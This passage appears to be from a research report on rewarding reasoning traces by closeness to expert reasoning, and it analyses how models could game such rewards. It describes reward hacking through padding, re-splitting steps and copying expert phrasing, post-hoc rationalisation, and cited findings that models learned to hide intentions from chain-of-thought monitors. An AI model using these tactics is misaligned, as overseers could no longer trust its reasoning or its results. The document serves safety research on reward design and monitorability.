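Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, saw the same pattern with two existing kinds of judge. Rewards rose while accuracy fell, and a measure of repetition that runs from 0 to 1 approached 1. Their own judge estimates *h*, the probability that a step is wrong given that all the steps before it were right, and the reward for the step is log(1 − *h*). This is never above zero, so an extra step can't raise the total. The total is the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is right, so good steps can't offset a bad one either. With no reward for right answers, training with this judge gave 77.8% accuracy on MATH500, compared with 71.6% with an ordinary judge.

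A transport reward lies between these cases. Padding can't raise it without limit, but it can still hide an error.

### Moving the boundaries between steps

If a program splits traces at line breaks, the model controls where its steps begin and end. In the dilution example, it could put the wrong claim in the same paragraph as a good step. The trace would then have two steps, and if the combined paragraph has a ground cost of 0.3 to the expert's step, the transport cost would be 0.20. The error would still be there, and the model would not have repeated anything. The model could also dilute the error by splitting its good steps into many short ones, with no two sentences alike.

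Both tricks are inferred rather than observed. Cheng and colleagues did observe a model that learned to put its entire solution into one step, but the cause was their way of calculating advantages, which penalised traces with more steps. A developer can make this harder by splitting the text at every sentence, though the model can still write longer sentences.

### Sounding like the expert

A model can also lower its ground costs by copying an expert's phrasing. A clinician might write that a cause "was considered unlikely because" of some finding, and the model could put those words in front of any claim. The case of the flipped sign showed that a wrong trace in the expert's words can rank closer to the expert's trace than a correct one that takes a different approach. It is unknown whether training on a transport cost would lead a model to copy phrasing in this way.

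*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) tested an extreme version with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The model had to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but the reward depended only on the response's length and the number of citations and legal terms in it. Citations became about ten times as common. Accuracy fell from 50.0%, no better than chance, to 7.2%, because the model mostly stopped giving an answer. The share of responses with an answer in the required form dropped from 90.0% to 10.9%.

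The responses grew to the 256-token limit, which may have cut off answers the model was about to give. This was also a single training run, and its reward did not depend on meaning at all. The run shows how quickly a model can learn to sound like an expert when nothing else earns a reward. A transport reward would also depend on meaning, so the effect should be weaker.

### Adding the expert's reasons afterwards

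In the psychosis case, a model could settle on "schizophrenia" immediately and then list the clinicians' three reasons. Neither the transport cost nor a correctness gate would detect this. Nobody appears to have observed this failure with a transport reward, so it remains an inference.

A model's reasoning can fail to match its answer even when the reward ignores the reasoning. Sun, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Thoughts with Answers*, trained models to find an object in a photograph that would serve a stated purpose, such as holding soapy water. The model reasons about which object to choose and then draws a box around it. When they rewarded only the position of the box, accuracy improved, but 15.8% of the newly correct boxes came with reasoning about a different object, 2.4 times the rate before training. A reward for expert-like reasoning could make such mismatches harder to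 notice, because the reasoning might then name the expected object however the model had chosen the box.

### Losing other methods

*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) models how training changes the balance between two correct traces, *a* and *b*:

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_a}{p_b} = \phi_a - \phi_b$$

Here *p* is the probability of a trace and *φ* is the score that drives the update. If GRPO rewards only right answers, the two scores are equal and the ratio stays the same on average. But nothing counteracts chance differences between batches, which can gradually eliminate the less common trace.

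A transport reward makes the scores unequal. Suppose every rollout in a group is right, and a fraction *q* of them use the expert's method and get slightly higher closeness scores than the rest. If all the rollouts with the same method have the same score, the gap between the two advantages is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

The gap is at least 2, however small the difference in closeness, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If the gap stays at 2 in the model above, an expert's method that starts with 20% of the probability reaches 93% after two units of training time and 99% after three.

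This is again an inference, but researchers have seen signs of narrowing with simpler rewards. *MS-TTRL* (2026) cites studies in which rewarding right answers raised success on a single attempt but lowered it over many attempts. *DRA-GRPO* (2025) points out that such rewards do not distinguish between different methods. A transport reward would go further by penalising unfamiliar ones. As evidence against this worry, Zheng and colleagues found that their gradient-based reward improved success over 16 attempts, though training lasted only 400 steps.

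### What readers can learn from a trace

People who supervise AI systems read reasoning traces to find out how a model reached its answer and whether it took a shortcut. A statement in a trace is good evidence if the model makes it much more often when it is true than when it is false.

Suppose a model says it relied on the drug level in 80% of the cases where it did and 10% of the cases where it didn't. If both kinds of case are equally common, a reader who sees the statement can be 89% confident that it is true. Training the model to be close to the clinicians might raise these rates to 98% and 70%. The statement would then appear in far more traces and make them look more thorough, but the reader could be only 58% confident that it is true.

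Researchers have reported that training can make a model's reasoning traces less reliable as evidence of how it thinks. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) links the problem to badly specified rewards, as its title indicates. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI found that penalising a model for revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought could teach it to hide those intentions while still misbehaving.

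A transport reward doesn't target admissions in this way, but it could still discourage them. An expert's published reasoning rarely includes "I am guessing here", so an honest remark like that would have no good match. If the remark replaced the wrong step in the dilution example, deleting the remark would lower the transport cost from 0.367 to 0.10.

### The case for rewarding traces

Some researchers argue that rewarding traces makes them easier to audit. In the chart experiments by Sinha and colleagues, a reader can tell from the trace whether a wrong answer came from misreading a value or from bad arithmetic. These traces were much easier for a language-model auditor to verify than traces from prompting or fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues also tested how much a trace raised another model's confidence in the right answer.

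*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) claims in its title that training can affect how well a model's reasoning can be monitored. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) proposes rewarding traces that carry information about the output, to discourage a model from hiding its reasoning. It also says that methods that improve faithfulness robustly and generally are lacking. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning can raise the reward while the model does not mention its shortcuts, and that other training made the shortcuts more visible.

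So a developer can't keep traces faithful just by leaving them out of the reward, as Yu and colleagues' experiments with outcome rewards also showed. But the methods that improve traces mostly reward facts that a program can check, or the connection between the trace and the answer, and a transport reward measures neither.

Rewarding the connection is also hard. Sun and colleagues score a trace by the probability that the model would give the right answer after it. They worry that if they just add this score to the reward for the box, a high score for one can make up for a low score for the other. So they add a third term, which they calculate by subtracting 0.1 from the box's overlap with the object and multiplying the result by the trace's score. This penalizes a good trace whose box misses the object, but with the weights they use, the penalty is only a tenth of the trace's own reward.

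Rewarding a trace therefore makes most sense when people will use it as a document whose claims they can check, and less sense when they want to know what the model was actually doing.

### Gates and checked answers

A correctness gate stops a model from earning a reward for expert-like reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) tested a gate with a different bonus, one for variety among solutions. When every answer could earn the bonus, the model wrote longer and longer responses, which earned more of it, and test performance fell sharply. A length penalty controlled the length, but performance was still poor. Restricting the bonus to correct answers worked much better.

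Checking the model's answers on even a few problems can help. When Cheng and colleagues added a reward for right answers on a tenth of their problems, the average score of the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model rose from 49.3% to 53.3%. Nearly all of this gain came from AMC23, a test with only 40 problems, but two other models also gained 2 to 3 points.

If the developer adds a reward for right answers instead of using a gate, that reward has to be large enough to matter. Sahoo and Shenk calculate that a bare "Answer: Yes" would score about −1.1 under their reward for legal style, while responses late in training averaged about 1.0. The reward for a right answer would have to be more than 2 to make the short response competitive.

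A gate on the final answer doesn't filter out traces that contain errors, padding or borrowed reasons but still reach the right answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) notes that a reward for matching the final answer is the same whether the model derived the answer or guessed it and then verified it.

### Stopping repetition

Many rewards include a penalty for repetition, such as the one Kansal and Jha used with their word-overlap reward. These penalties stop literal copying but can miss subtler repetition. In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, long, repetitive solutions began to pass as correct, and training collapsed within five updates. When they gave these solutions no reward, the model learned to repeat itself in ways their detector missed.

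With a transport reward, the program could merge model steps with nearly identical embeddings before assigning weights. This would raise the padded trace's transport cost from 0.189 back to 0.367, even if the copies used different words. Merging wouldn't help if the model padded its trace with different true remarks.

Limiting the length of traces, one of the remedies in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), would restrict every kind of dilution. With at most six steps, the transport cost in the example couldn't fall below about 0.23. But hard problems often need long traces.

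The developer could also replace the average. Cheng and colleagues give the worst steps by far the most weight, while Gao and colleagues ignore any step that is good enough and add up the shortfalls of the rest. The next table applies both ideas to transport, counting a ground cost of 0.3 or less as good enough. Lower scores are better, and repeated steps share their matches equally.

| Trace | Transport cost | Worst steps dominate | Sum of costs above 0.3 |
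|---|---|---|---|
| Two good steps and an error | 0.367 | 0.899 | 0.60 |
| The same, with each good step written four times | 0.189 | 0.898 | 0.60 |
| M1, M2, M3 from the psychosis case | 0.283 | 0.535 | 0.25 |
| M1 written three times | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.45 |
| M1 alone | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.15 |

Both alternatives remove the benefit of padding but create other problems. When the worst steps dominate, repeating the copper step scores better than covering both the copper and the drug, because the harmless remark in M3 now has about 96% of the weight. Adding up the costs above 0.3 favours the model that mentions the copper once and stops. It seems safer to keep the transport cost to measure coverage and add one of these rules to check for errors.

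### Limiting drift and changing the references

A penalty for drifting from the original model discourages very unusual text, such as strings of emoji. It helps less against an exploit that needs only a small change. Sahoo and Shenk used such a penalty, but accuracy on their held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3% between steps 15 and 45, when the KL divergence was still only about 0.007. Pappone and colleagues also used a drift penalty with their embedding-based reward, but acknowledge that a model could still game the reward in unforeseen ways.

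Changing the references during training could make it harder for a model to earn reward by copying one expert's phrases. A developer might have several people or models rewrite each expert trace and use a different version in each round. All rollouts in a group would need to be scored against the same version, or differences between the versions would affect the advantages. This safeguard is untested here, and it wouldn't prevent dilution, because padding lowers the transport cost to every version. The model would also remain tied to the expert's method unless some of the references solved the problem differently.

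### Independent judges and early stopping

A developer needs a way to notice when the reward no longer tracks the quality of the reasoning. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect empty legal style, but it depended almost entirely on response length, which training on the reward also increased. After training, nearly every response scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer separate good responses from bad ones. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a warning measure must be independent of the reward.

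A second embedding model probably isn't an independent enough check on a transport reward, since many embedding models have trouble with negation and numbers. Better checks include accuracy on new problems, success over many attempts, and experts who judge a sample of traces without seeing the reference. If the developer adds one of these measures to the reward, it stops being an independent check because the model can learn to exploit it too.

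Early stopping uses such a measure to end training before the damage is serious, which requires frequent checks. Sahoo and Shenk's model lost a third of its accuracy in the first tenth of training. The collapse in Cheng and colleagues' run took five updates, but they saved a copy of the model only every 50. Early stopping also doesn't fix the flaw in the reward, so it limits how much the developer can gain from further training.

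### Scoring only the actions

The developer can leave the private chain of thought out of the reward, as Deng and colleagues did, and score only the model's actions or finished solution. This protects oversight better than the other safeguards do, because it removes the direct pressure to make the private reasoning look like an expert's. The protection may be incomplete, because Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) report that training on outputs alone can also make a model's chain of thought less open, even on tasks outside the training.

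The model could still dilute its finished solution or copy phrases into it, and the solution might not reflect how the model reached its answer. But supervisors could compare the solution with the model's private reasoning, and a mismatch could be a useful warning.
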